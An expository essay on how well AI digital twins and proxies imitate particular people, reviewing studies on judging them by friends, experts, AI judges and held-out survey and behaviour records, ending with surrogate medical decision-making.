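This makes sense if a judge must have had the chance to see the behaviour in question, as in Funder's account of how people judge personality. A sister who phones every Sunday may know about the failed exam and the new boyfriend, but she has had little chance to learn how the person types. A colleague who exchanges twenty messages a day with that person has seen thousands of examples.

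Closeness may still make a difference. People tend to text those they are close to, so the effect of closeness is hard to separate from that of texting, and an effect can be real without reaching statistical significance. Closeness may also matter more for things that do not show in a text, as it did for hard-to-see traits in Connelly and Ones's analysis. For example, a husband may be no better than a colleague at recognising how his wife uses emoji, but much better at judging whether she would agree to a transfer abroad. None of the three experiments asked friends to judge a decision like that.

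Research on voices is also mixed. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish listeners to tell real clips of celebrities from clones. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they did not, which is not a significant difference. But people may know the voices of those close to them better than they know a celebrity's. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cites research suggesting that people have much more robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, and suggests that such listeners may be harder to fool with a clone.

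The evidence so far suggests that people who know someone judge that person's manner better than strangers do, and that among them, those who know the person through the same medium have an advantage. This is a narrower claim than Wellyanto and colleagues make. It is still unknown whether a spouse or parent does better than an ordinary friend, because Guo and colleagues excluded immediate relatives and Shi and colleagues found no clear benefit.

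People also write differently to different readers. Brunet describes a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different instruments, and two people equally close to someone can differ just as much. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early version of their system only the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to his family, it was polite and reserved. It was aggressively flirty when they gave it only his Tinder messages.

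Both versions drew on messages he had really sent, but his mother would presumably have said that the flirty one was nothing like her son, and a woman he had met on Tinder might have said the same of the polite one. A friend who rejects a proxy's email to an accountant may only be noticing that the person never writes to friends that way. The accountant, who has ten years of the person's tax emails, could be the better judge.

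## What can strangers, experts and AI judges tell us?

The accountant sees only one side of the person, but has ten years of emails to judge by. A third party has no such history and can compare a proxy only with whatever somebody supplies. A stranger can judge whether a message sounds human from the message alone, but needs samples of the person's writing to check whether the message is consistent with them, and the person's instructions to check whether the proxy broke any.

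Broken instructions are the easiest to judge. If a woman told her proxy not to sell her bike for less than $50 and it accepted $38, anyone can see the mistake without knowing her. AI judges also do well with clear written standards. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human raters and an AI judge scored 2,830 pairs of replies against written lists of what a particular user wanted, and they favoured the same reply in 97.5% of pairs. But these pairs were easy to judge, as the human raters gave the better replies an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. An instruction like "be friendly but firm" would leave much more room for disagreement.

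Likeness is harder to judge. The strangers in Guo and colleagues' experiment had only a basic profile of the volunteer, and they preferred an imitation to the volunteer's own replies. An expert on someone's published work has far more evidence to judge from, often without knowing the author personally.

### Picking out Daniel Dennett

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) revisits an early test of such experts. In the early 2020s, Schwitzgebel and three colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each question four times. Judges saw the five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

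Twenty-five experts on Dennett's philosophy were right 51% of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Another 98 ordinary research participants, who only had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, were close to chance. Familiarity with philosophy apparently helped a lot, but specialising in Dennett added little. However, the blog readers had probably read some of Dennett's work, since they volunteered for a quiz about him.

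Expertise misled the judges on one question, which asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose an answer in which the model said that some existing robots have them. Dennett had replied that today's machines don't have beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five experts chose his reply, as many as would be expected from random guessing.

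The experts had a good reason. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for the view that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well. On this view, even a chess computer has beliefs. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but that scepticism is a much smaller part of his work. The experts were likely to miss the model's mistake because it had learned from the same books as they had.

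Schwitzgebel thinks the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own. A museum might want a twin like that, but a proxy meant to speak for Dennett in his last years that gave this answer would have misrepresented him, and the experts would have approved it. A developer could give recent writing more weight, though Schwitzgebel warns that relying too heavily on a small set of texts can make a model unstable.

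GPT-3 is long out of date, and experts would probably find it harder to tell a current model from the person it imitates. Most people, like Ruth, also have no experts on their writing, so researchers who want to check thousands of imitations of ordinary people mostly use AI judges.

### How a language model judges a twin

A researcher using a language model as a judge gives it criteria and the text to assess, and the model returns a score or picks a winner. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early work in which strong models agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. But people can agree on which reply is better without knowing which one a particular person would have written.

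*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to assess imitations of users of a Chinese microblogging site, users of the messaging app Telegram, and characters from eight novels. A model received someone's earlier posts, conversations or background, along with a new message or situation to respond to. In one task, the model had to pick the real reply from four options. In the others, it wrote its own reply, which GPT-5 judged in two ways. One was to pick the reply that best suited the person from the imitation and three distractors. The other was to compare the imitation with the real reply and score its opinions, logic and style from 1 to 5.

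The best imitator, GPT-5-Chat, won 48.5% of the comparisons with distractors, where chance was 25%. Its average score against the real replies was only 2.13.

Three human experts then judged 50 items of each kind, so that Du and colleagues could compare their verdicts with GPT-5's. For the comparisons with distractors, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

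κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5's kappa with the human judges was 0.646, and the human judges' kappa with each other was 0.673. If all four options were equally popular, a kappa of 0.646 would mean that GPT-5 and the human judges agreed on about 73% of items. On the scores from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.591 between GPT-5 and the human judges and 0.605 between human judges.

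GPT-5 therefore agreed with the human judges almost as well as they agreed with each other. But those judges were strangers to the people in question, so the result supports using GPT-5 in place of strangers, not friends. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) has the same limitation. Its AI judge agreed with the human majority in 90% of cases about which reply was more personalised and useful, but the human judges were nine computer science students rather than the users the replies were meant for.

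Du and colleagues also tested how well strangers can use samples. Three experts read a microblogger's past posts and then tried to pick the real reply out of four. They were right 64% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5-Chat 60%, a difference of three items out of 50. These 50 items may have been easier than most, because GPT-5-Chat scored only 46.9% on the full set of 2,000. Samples clearly help, but the experts still failed to recognise the person's own words about a third of the time.

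### Measuring style

A style embedding is a list of numbers that represents how someone writes. To produce one, researchers train a model on sets of three texts, two by one author in different conversations and a third by someone else in the same conversation as one of them. They adjust the model until the texts by the same author get more similar numbers than the texts from the same conversation. This teaches it to rely on habits such as punctuation and phrasing more than on the topic. A program can then compare texts a and b by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

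similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared this method with GPT-4o as a judge. Each of 600 human-written passages came with the author's real continuation and continuations by GPT-4o and Llama. The embedding method picked whichever continuation was more similar to the original passage, while the judge read the texts and chose the one it judged to be human. The table shows how often each was right.

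| Type of text | Embedding, against GPT-4o's text | Judge, against GPT-4o's text | Embedding, against Llama's text | Judge, against Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| Podcasts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
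| All | 82% | 68% | 81% | 85% |

On podcasts, the judge mistook GPT-4o's version for the human one two times out of three, which is significantly worse than guessing. In an example Abbas gives, the real speaker rambles a little and the AI's version is polished and rhetorical. The embedding's perfect score is also suspicious, since the embedding may have relied on a quirk of how the podcasts were transcribed. Still, a proxy that chats or takes phone calls will produce text more like a podcast than a journal article, so a judge that prefers polish is a poor choice for evaluating it.

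Telling a human from a machine is also easier than telling whether a machine has captured one particular person. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues tested how well various judges could tell which of two texts was closer in style to a sample of an author's writing. GPT-4.1, the best judge, was right 96% of the time when the wrong text came from another genre, and 81% when it came from another author in the same genre. Its accuracy fell to 68% when an AI had written both texts but had seen the author's work for only one of them. On this last test, style embeddings got 56% to 58%, and BLEU, a decades-old measure that counts matching words and phrases, got 63%, not significantly worse than GPT-4.1.

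A company choosing between two versions of a proxy is in that last situation. The judges may have scored low partly because the AI had picked up little of the author's style for them to detect. Jangra and colleagues found that combining different measures consistently worked better than using any single one.

### When the imitation beats the original

Different measures can also disagree about which imitation is best. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a language model write 1,000 posts using four methods, three of which imitated one of 50 bloggers. An AI judge read ten of each blogger's posts, listed five distinctive traits, and checked other texts for those traits. Across the 1,000 posts, the resulting trait scores were almost uncorrelated (0.013) with similarity scores from LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise authors.

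The judge found 43% of the traits in the bloggers' own unseen posts, but 54% in imitations based on an AI-written description of their style. The description and the list of traits both came from asking a model what stood out about the blogger, so the imitations were in effect based on the traits the judge was looking for. The friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study noticed much the same exaggeration when they complained about emojis, but this judge gave higher scores for it.

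The judge also produced a different list of traits each time. Sawant divided the number of traits two lists shared by the number of different traits across both. The average was 0.22, so two lists of five typically had only about two traits in common. When the judge instead had to decide whether two posts could be by the same person, its answer was yes for only 30% of the bloggers' own posts, compared with 36% of posts from the most successful imitation method.

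LUAR rated every kind of AI text as less similar to the target blogger (0.51 at best) than two different bloggers were to each other (0.63), apparently because it was detecting the AI's own style. But when Sawant compared AI texts only with one another, LUAR's scores showed quite well which blogger each text was meant to imitate. An embedding is therefore more useful for comparing a woman's twin with other people's twins than with her own writing.

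AI judges seem to do better with more specific questions. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen judge's accuracy on difficult cases, by the stricter of two measures, rose from 0.36 when it gave a single overall verdict to about 0.62 when it scored an aspect such as stance or style. Forer had also found overall verdicts more misleading than specific ones. But AI judges may still misidentify who is talking. In *PersonaEval* (2025), people identified the speaker in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos 90.8% of the time, compared with about 69% for the best models. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap.

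### A preference for familiar text

The same company's models may both write a proxy's messages and judge them. In TwinVoice, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5-Chat by 76.2% to 71.2% at picking a person's real reply, a task that needs no judge. When the two models wrote replies and GPT-5 judged them, GPT-5-Chat scored slightly higher, 48.5% to 47.9%. GPT-5-Chat may be better at writing replies than at picking them, or GPT-5 may favour text like its own.

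A judge may prefer text from its own model family because that text is better. To account for this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models assess the same replies, in 9,312 judgments. On average, a family's replies got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. Comparing only how each judge treated its own family's replies and those of other families would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, although both gave their own family a boost of 7.6 points.

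The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and this was closely related to the size of their bias. They don't seem to need to know who wrote a text to be biased toward it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The women in Mitterer and colleagues' accent experiment showed a similar bias.

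Not every study finds this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own. Using a judge from a different model family than the proxy's is still an easy precaution, because a related judge may find it natural when the proxy slips from its owner's style into its model's usual phrasing.

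AI judges can also be inconsistent. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two replies, the winner changed in 55% of pairs. Researchers can ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but they then learn nothing from that pair. Verdicts can also differ between judges. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), one model flagged 42% of a set of replies for agreeing with the user inappropriately, while two others flagged 32% and 31%. Even a consistent judge can be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small models whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters.

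### Predicting one person's verdict

An AI judge might be more useful if it could learn what a particular person would approve of. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the verdicts of 32 trained annotators. Each had judged 100 pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one reply or staying neutral. With three options, a random guess would match an annotator a third of the time.

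Models that knew nothing about the annotator matched 50% of the annotator's verdicts on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. The recommended setup, which added eight of the annotator's earlier verdicts and spoken explanations of them, matched 56% and 58%. The explanations helped, but adding records of what annotators clicked on and for how long generally made the predictions worse.

Despite these gains, the predictions did not significantly beat always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. Annotators disagreed with the majority on about a fifth of items, and on those the models were right only about 36% of the time, barely better than chance. Annotators who often disagreed with others were the hardest to predict. Newer models might do better, but He and colleagues did not measure how often annotators would repeat their own verdicts, so it is unclear how much improvement is possible.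 The annotators were also judging a chatbot's replies, and a person may object to a message sent in her own name for reasons her earlier verdicts don't reveal.

### The typical and the individual

Third parties have advantages over the person and her friends. A stranger has no self-image or friendship to protect. An AI judge can read far more than any friend would. Du and colleagues could test a model on one of their three groups, each with up to 2,500 items, in under two hours.

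Pooling the verdicts of several judges also helps, but it can't remove a mistake they all share. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the Turing test relies on the average verdict of a jury, and so measures whether a machine behaves like a typical person. Differences between people count as error around the average. That may be acceptable for a machine that only has to seem human, but a proxy has to reproduce some of those differences, and a jury that has never met the person may mark them as faults.

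Kabbach also points out that people taking such a test may behave as they think a normal person would. If a researcher asks a woman to write a few messages for strangers to compare with her proxy's, she may tidy them up. Messages she sent before she knew about the test would be a better standard.

Kabbach uses spelling as an example of an ideal that real people rarely live up to. Suppose a man always writes "definately". A stranger who sees only his proxy's messages will probably think the misspelling is a fault, but a stranger who also has twenty of his emails can see that the correct spelling would be out of character for him. If the proxy drafts his letter of resignation, though, those emails probably won't show whether he wants to leave.

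## Can records of past choices replace human judges?

People leave plenty of evidence about their smaller choices and opinions, though hardly anyone has a record of past resignations. Researchers can score a twin against this evidence without asking anyone whether the twin seems right. The score depends on what the record contains and what the researchers compare the score with, but not on how well a person knows her own habits, how often her friends text her or whether a stranger prefers polished prose.

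### Holding back some of the answers

In held-out testing, researchers build a twin from some of a person's answers and score it on the rest. Suppose a woman answers 100 survey questions. The researchers give a model 80 of her answers, ask it to predict the other 20 and count the matches. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset built for such tests. The dataset covers more than 2,000 people and has 500 questions for building each twin and 88 for testing it.

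A perfect score would be an unfair target, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers therefore ask the person the same questions again later and measure her test-retest consistency, the share of answers she repeats. Normalised accuracy compares the twin with that figure:

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ the person's test-retest consistency

If she repeats 80% of her answers and the twin matches 68% of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 ÷ 0.80, or 0.85. Most of that score may not reflect anything specific to her. A generic model with no data about her might match 64% just by giving common answers, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.80, so her personal data would have added only 0.05.

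A more informative measure is how far the twin gets from the generic model's score towards the person's own consistency. Here that is (68 − 64) ÷ (80 − 64), or a quarter of the way.

Normalised accuracy can also overstate how well a twin matches an inconsistent person. If a man repeats only 60% of his answers and his twin matches 54%, the twin scores 0.90 despite being wrong nearly half the time. Scores can even exceed 1. Suppose another man answers each question at random, saying yes nine times out of ten. Two rounds of his answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always answers yes will match him 90% of the time and score 1.10.

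### Interviews with 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential test of this kind. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the original twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

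In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of twin on 150 survey questions.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matched the person's answer | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin built from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin built from a short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
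| Twin built from other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin built from both | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The demographic twins scored 0.76, only slightly above the 0.75 from giving everybody the most common answer. The twins built from interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that 0.75 and people's own consistency, so the personal data clearly helped.

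A twin could also score well because the interview had already covered the test questions. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. But the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. It is legitimate for a twin to use such clues, but its use of them suggests that it will do worse on subjects that never came up in the interview.

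The twins' accuracy depended more on the facts in the interviews than on how the participants talked. When a model reduced each interview to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

The results were very different for the games, which included deciding how much money to share with a stranger and how much to trust one with. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. The average error was 0.29 for the twins built from interviews and surveys, 0.27 for the demographic twins, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody. Two hours of conversation and a long survey did not improve predictions of what people would do with real money. For anyone planning to let a proxy bargain for them, this result matters more than the 0.92.

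Five of the researchers have a stake in companies that sell or use simulations of people, although the study began before those companies existed. They reported the poor results on the games as well as the good results on the survey.

### Nineteen new studies

The Twin-2K-500 twins had also scored well at first, with a normalised accuracy of 0.88 on held-out questions, but nobody had compared them with twins given only a person's demographics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in the 19 studies that Wellyanto and colleagues cite. The researchers asked the people behind the twins new questions about subjects such as sharing news, applying for jobs and hiring by algorithm. They then put the same questions to the twins, which had more than 500 of each person's earlier answers.

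Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. For each of the 164 outcomes, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the people's own, then averaged the correlations.

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
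|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, just random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic ones, but they did better on correlation. This can happen because correlation is higher when predictions put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point each time, but only the full twins correctly show who feels less in control.

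They describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers were too alike, varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins also relied on stereotypes, since their answers were closer still to those of the demographic twins. They were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. Their opinions were skewed, for example towards trusting other people and accepting hiring by algorithm. Finally, they were too rational, giving facts that real people didn't know and avoiding errors that real people made.

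This last distortion can matter a great deal. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested twins on a well-known scenario about whether to accept a vaccine. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but with five of the models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did. A proxy that accepts a vaccine its owner would refuse misrepresents her, even if accepting is the better medical decision.

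### How both results can hold

Part of the large gap between a normalised accuracy of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.20 comes from how the figures are calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in Park and colleagues' study compare answers across questions for each person, whereas their own compare answers across people for each question.

Suppose Ann rates holidays 7 and dental work 2, while Ben rates them 6 and 1. A model that predicts 6.5 and 1.5 for both of them correlates perfectly with each person's answers because it captures the general preference for holidays over dental work, but its predictions don't distinguish Ann from Ben. The employees' ratings in the ASPECT study showed a similar pattern, and Zhang and Ma found it in the Twin-2K-500 twins too. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but most correlations across people were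 below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

Park and colleagues' personality results also show how much generic knowledge can contribute to a correlation across questions. Their demographic twins' predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's scores on five traits, yet the twins' errors were as large as if they had predicted the average score for everybody.

But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because the twins built from interviews and surveys also matched many more answers than a generic guess did. Park and colleagues tested directly whether the twins were too alike. The demographic twins agreed with an uninformed model 75% of the time and with their own person only 61% of the time. The twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed model 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time, so on this survey, at least,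 they did reflect individual people.

The remaining gap most likely comes from how closely the personal data related to the questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which people naturally discuss when they tell their life story. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where responses were hard to predict from a person's earlier answers. To test how much those answers could help, they trained a conventional statistical model on as many as 650 other participants' responses to the question it had to predict. Its correlation with people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. They also tried several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version of the twins had a correlation above 0.232. Better models may get more out of the same data, but they can't recover information the data doesn't contain.

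A proxy's score on held-out questions is therefore good evidence only of how well it would answer similar questions. A woman's AI proxy might predict her views on taxes very well and still predict poorly how much she would lend her cousin.

### Getting the average right and the people wrong

Twins can also look accurate because they reproduce a famous finding. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether twins could replace some participants in an experiment. They reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing people in two conditions.

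One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. The framing changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the general effect reasonably well. But their answers gave no information about who would answer higher or lower than others. When Wang and colleagues compared people only with others in the same condition, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

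The highest correlation was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Twins can therefore be right about the average effect but wrong about individuals, or the other way around.

Wang and colleagues use this correlation, ρ, to work out how many human participants the twins could replace. Under ideal conditions, adding twins' predictions to the human data can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To make up for a missing 10% of participants, ρ² would have to exceed 0.10, which means a ρ above about 0.316. None of the 12 experiments reached that level, so a researcher who was 10% short of the planned sample could not have used these twins to fill the gap.

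Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Wang and colleagues also tested six models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should make their answers much easier to predict. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of only 0.222. They were studying how to run experiments, not whether to trust one person's proxy, but a proxy needs the same kind of information. A proxy that can predict only how most people would react will be wrong whenever its owner would react differently.

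### Twins that meet strangers

People answer surveys alone, but a proxy may have to deal with someone else. In *CogniPair*, the earlier study of simulated speed dates, people watched their twins and then agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later and much harder test by some of the same researchers, compared twins' ratings of conversation partners with ratings their owners had already given.

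The researchers used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They held out 355 calls between 710 people and built each person's twin from that person's other calls, using a short profile, personality ratings and three excerpts of conversation. They then simulated four meetings between each pair of twins and had each twin rate the other. Finally, they compared each pair's average rating with the average the two real people had given.

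| What the prediction was based on | Correlation with how much the real pair liked each other |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from other calls | 0.330 |
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
| The real conversation, rated by the same model | 0.321 |
| Another pair of twins' conversation | −0.038 |

The twins' conversations predicted liking nearly as well as the real conversations did when the same model read both. The twins' conversations also contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked. But the questionnaires and past ratings alone predicted liking better than the twins did, so a study without that comparison would have made the twins look more useful than they were.

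The last row is a swap control. When Ye and colleagues gave the model a conversation between the wrong pair of twins, the correlation disappeared. When they gave it the right conversation but somebody else's profile, most of the correlation remained. The useful information was therefore in what the twins said to each other, rather than in the profile of the person whose rating the model was predicting.

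Predicting whether two people will get along is different from judging as one of them would. A twin's rating of a partner correlated with its owner's rating at only 0.23 to 0.24. The two people's ratings of each other correlated at 0.245, so the partner's rating predicted the owner's about as well as the twin's did. When two people had rated each other differently, the twins identified who liked the other more 53% to 54% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. Comparing the ratings each person had given in other calls identified the right person 56% of the time.

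The twins also gave lower ratings than their owners, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0. When Ye and colleagues gave each twin its owner's average past rating, the twins' average rose to 5.7 and the correlation with their owners' ratings rose to 0.284. But when they supplied another person's past ratings, the correlation fell to 0.005. The twins relied heavily on whatever past ratings they received. A simple formula that combined a twin's original rating with its owner's past ratings did at least as well.

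Ye and colleagues also trained some twins to sound more like their owners, and those twins' predictions got worse. But the training worked badly, and many of the altered twins repeated whole sentences, which the real speakers never did. The result therefore doesn't mean that imitating someone's manner well harms a twin's judgment.

The test was hard partly for reasons unrelated to the twins. Most people gave high ratings, which left little variation to predict, and each person had only one to three past ratings. The twins also ran on a single open model with 27 billion parameters, because the researchers could not send the recordings to outside companies. A larger model with years of someone's ratings might do considerably better.

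### The person's own word again

Most of these scores still depend on what people say about themselves. If a woman says she rarely argues and her AI twin predicts that answer, the twin gets full marks even if she argues every day. When Vazire and Mehl recorded students' daily lives, the students' ratings of their own behaviour correlated with the recordings at only 0.26.

Asking her again two weeks later doesn't solve this, because she may make the same mistake twice. In Park and colleagues' study, people's two sets of personality scores correlated at 0.95, which shows that their views of themselves were stable but not that they were accurate. Testing the twin against a held-out survey means the person no longer judges it directly, but the standard is still how she sees herself.

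That is the right standard for some questions. A person is mostly the authority on how much they liked a stranger, and a recording of the call could not easily prove them wrong. The problem arises when someone treats a twin's score on questions about conduct as evidence of what the person would actually do.

Participants in the economic games chose with real money, so the games came closer to measuring conduct, but the interviews and surveys didn't help there. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. One remedy they propose is to add records of observed behaviour. They cite work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use.

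### When the record is out of date

Records of behaviour also go out of date. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used answers from older surveys to predict how Americans would protect their privacy in 2023. Profiles from 2019 still worked well. Profiles based on people's behaviour in 2014 did noticeably worse, scoring 0.676 against a baseline of 0.780, where 1 means the predicted spread of answers exactly matched the real one.

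The study compared groups of respondents, so it doesn't show how much any one person had changed. Technology had also changed, so someone who was careful about privacy in 2014 might have needed different habits to be careful in 2023. Attitudes towards privacy seemed to last longer than specific habits, but they were worse at predicting what individuals did. A developer may therefore have to choose between better predictions from recent behaviour and longer-lasting information from attitudes.

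Telling a twin the date may not be enough to update it. Zhang and Ma gave twins different dates and news events while asking them questions from a survey conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but for three of the four, accuracy hardly changed.

A retest after two weeks won't reveal such changes either, since it mostly measures everyday inconsistency. Xu and colleagues recommend testing a professional's twin on new cases that the professional also decides, with comparable information, and recording any uncertainty or change of position. Suppose an analyst stops trusting a supplier's forecasts after a bad year. A twin that still relies on them would match her old decisions but not her new ones. A researcher who mixed the two periods and had no note of when and why she changed her mind might conclude that she was just inconsistent.

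Even an up-to-date record can be a poor guide to what someone wants. If a man means to stop at two drinks but usually orders a third, a held-out test would reward his proxy for ordering the third. Newer bar bills would show if he had cut down, but they wouldn't show that he was trying to and failing.

The same problem arises with more serious matters. A father who has ignored his son's messages for ten years may regret ignoring every one of them. A proxy that learned from his phone would predict, probably correctly, that he won't answer the next message, but that prediction would be a bad reason to leave it unanswered on his behalf.

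Researchers could ask the person which of his past choices he would make again, and score the proxy only on those. He might disown a choice just because it makes him look bad, so they would have to treat his answers with some care. But the phone record doesn't show which silences he regrets, so they would have to ask him.

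## Who judges when the person cannot?

If that father has a severe stroke, nobody can ask him what he regrets not saying. Someone else will have to say what he would want, and he will not be able to correct them. Families and doctors have long faced this problem with medical treatment, and researchers have measured how well they handle it.

### What would the patient have chosen?

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

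A person who decides for a patient like S is called a surrogate, and is usually a relative. In many countries surrogates must use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were able to, rather than the one they think is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what she would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should act on the answer. Studies of accuracy can only test how well surrogates answer the factual question.

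Even that is hard to test because S can't reveal the right answer, so researchers study patients who can still speak. Each patient reads hypothetical cases and says which treatments they would want, and their surrogate separately predicts those answers. In one case, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The patient and surrogate are asked about treatments such as trying to revive the patient if their heart stops.

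*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Perhaps these discussions were too general, since someone who says "I don't want to be a vegetable" has not said whether they would want pneumonia treated if they had dementia.

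Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. That is a little harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But giving everyone the most common answer can be more accurate than a coin toss. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who answered "no" for all of them would be right 75% of the time.

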